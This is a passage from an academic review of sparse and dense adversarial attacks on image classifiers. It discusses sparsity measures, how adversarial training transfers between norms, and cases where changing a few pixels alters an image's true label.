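for values of p from 1, which gives the L1 norm, to 2, which gives L2. They attacked nine networks on four datasets and set each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. Their two sparsity scores measure how unevenly a perturbation is distributed, so many tiny changes count for little. One of them, the Hoyer measure, is

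(√n − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√n − 1).

It equals 1 if a single entry changes and 0 if all entries change equally.

Both scores generally fell as p rose towards 2, but with a peak near p = 1.3. Part of this irregularity comes from the attacks. Duhme and colleagues used L1-APGD at p = 1 and another algorithm for larger p, and the scores changed abruptly between 1 and 1.01. Their text is inconsistent about which algorithm scored as sparser, but L1-APGD changed more pixels on most networks. The measured sparsity of a perturbation therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the norm.

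Duhme and colleagues also trained networks on attacks with random values of p between 1 and 2. After this training, attacks with p near 1 had to change a large share of the image, and the researchers conclude that the training works particularly well against sparse attacks. This goes further than the evidence, because none of these attacks minimised the number of changed pixels, and Shirian and colleagues had found that an L1 attack can often succeed with either concentrated or widely spread changes. Running a few-pixel attack on the trained networks would test the claim directly.

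### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

If sparse and dense errors had a single cause, training that removed one kind should remove the other. *SparseFool* tested a ResNet-18 trained against dense L-infinity perturbations on CIFAR-10. This training raised the median share of pixels the attack had to change from 1.27% to 2.44%, or from 13 pixels to 25. The paper calls this a slight improvement, although the number nearly doubled.

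In the larger comparison by Zhong and Liu, training against other norms also helped somewhat at ten pixels, but much less at 20. At ten pixels, robustness rose from L-infinity to L2 to L1 training. This order fits how much each training budget lets a few pixels change, although the networks differed in other ways too. The L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets a single pixel change by only 0.03 per channel, the L2 budget of 0.5 allows 0.29, and the L1 budget of 12 is enough to change four pixels completely.

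Linear classifiers suggest that robustness to sparse attacks should carry over to dense ones better than the reverse. A classifier that relies on a single pixel can withstand large dense changes, but changing that pixel breaks it, so dense robustness guarantees no sparse robustness. In the other direction, the 20 most influential of 1,024 pixels have at least 20/1,024 of the total influence, so a linear classifier that withstands every 20-pixel change must also withstand dense changes of up to 20/1,024 of the pixel range, or about 5/255. This guarantee is about half as large if pixel values can typically move through only half their range.

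This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, but the calculation is a reason to run the reverse test. If a network like sTRADES resisted dense attacks no better than an ordinary one, that would be good evidence that the two weaknesses are largely separate.

### When a few pixels could change the true label

All these comparisons assume that the correct label stays the same. This is usually safe for a photograph with 20 changed pixels, but less so for simple or very small images. In an MNIST example from Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, an attack turned an 8 into a 2. The part of the perturbation along the surface of natural images darkened the strokes that close the two loops, though only faintly. A sparse attack can turn those pixels completely black. Strokes in MNIST are only a few pixels wide, so cutting a loop open might take fewer than ten pixels. A 9 with its loop cut open at the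 bottom may really look like a 7.

The study of human readers by Papernot and colleagues is consistent with this, since people misread digits about twice as often after JSMA had changed up to 112 pixels. Small traffic signs could have the same problem. In a photograph of 15 by 15 pixels, only a handful of pixels may distinguish a 30 from an 80. In a medical scan, a few bright pixels can be what a doctor is looking for.

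In such cases, a classifier may be right to change its answer. This also limits what a certificate can show. If changing eight pixels turns one digit into another, an eight-pixel certificate guarantees that the classifier will misread the new digit. Asking people to label the altered images without seeing the originals would show at which pixel budgets this starts to matter.
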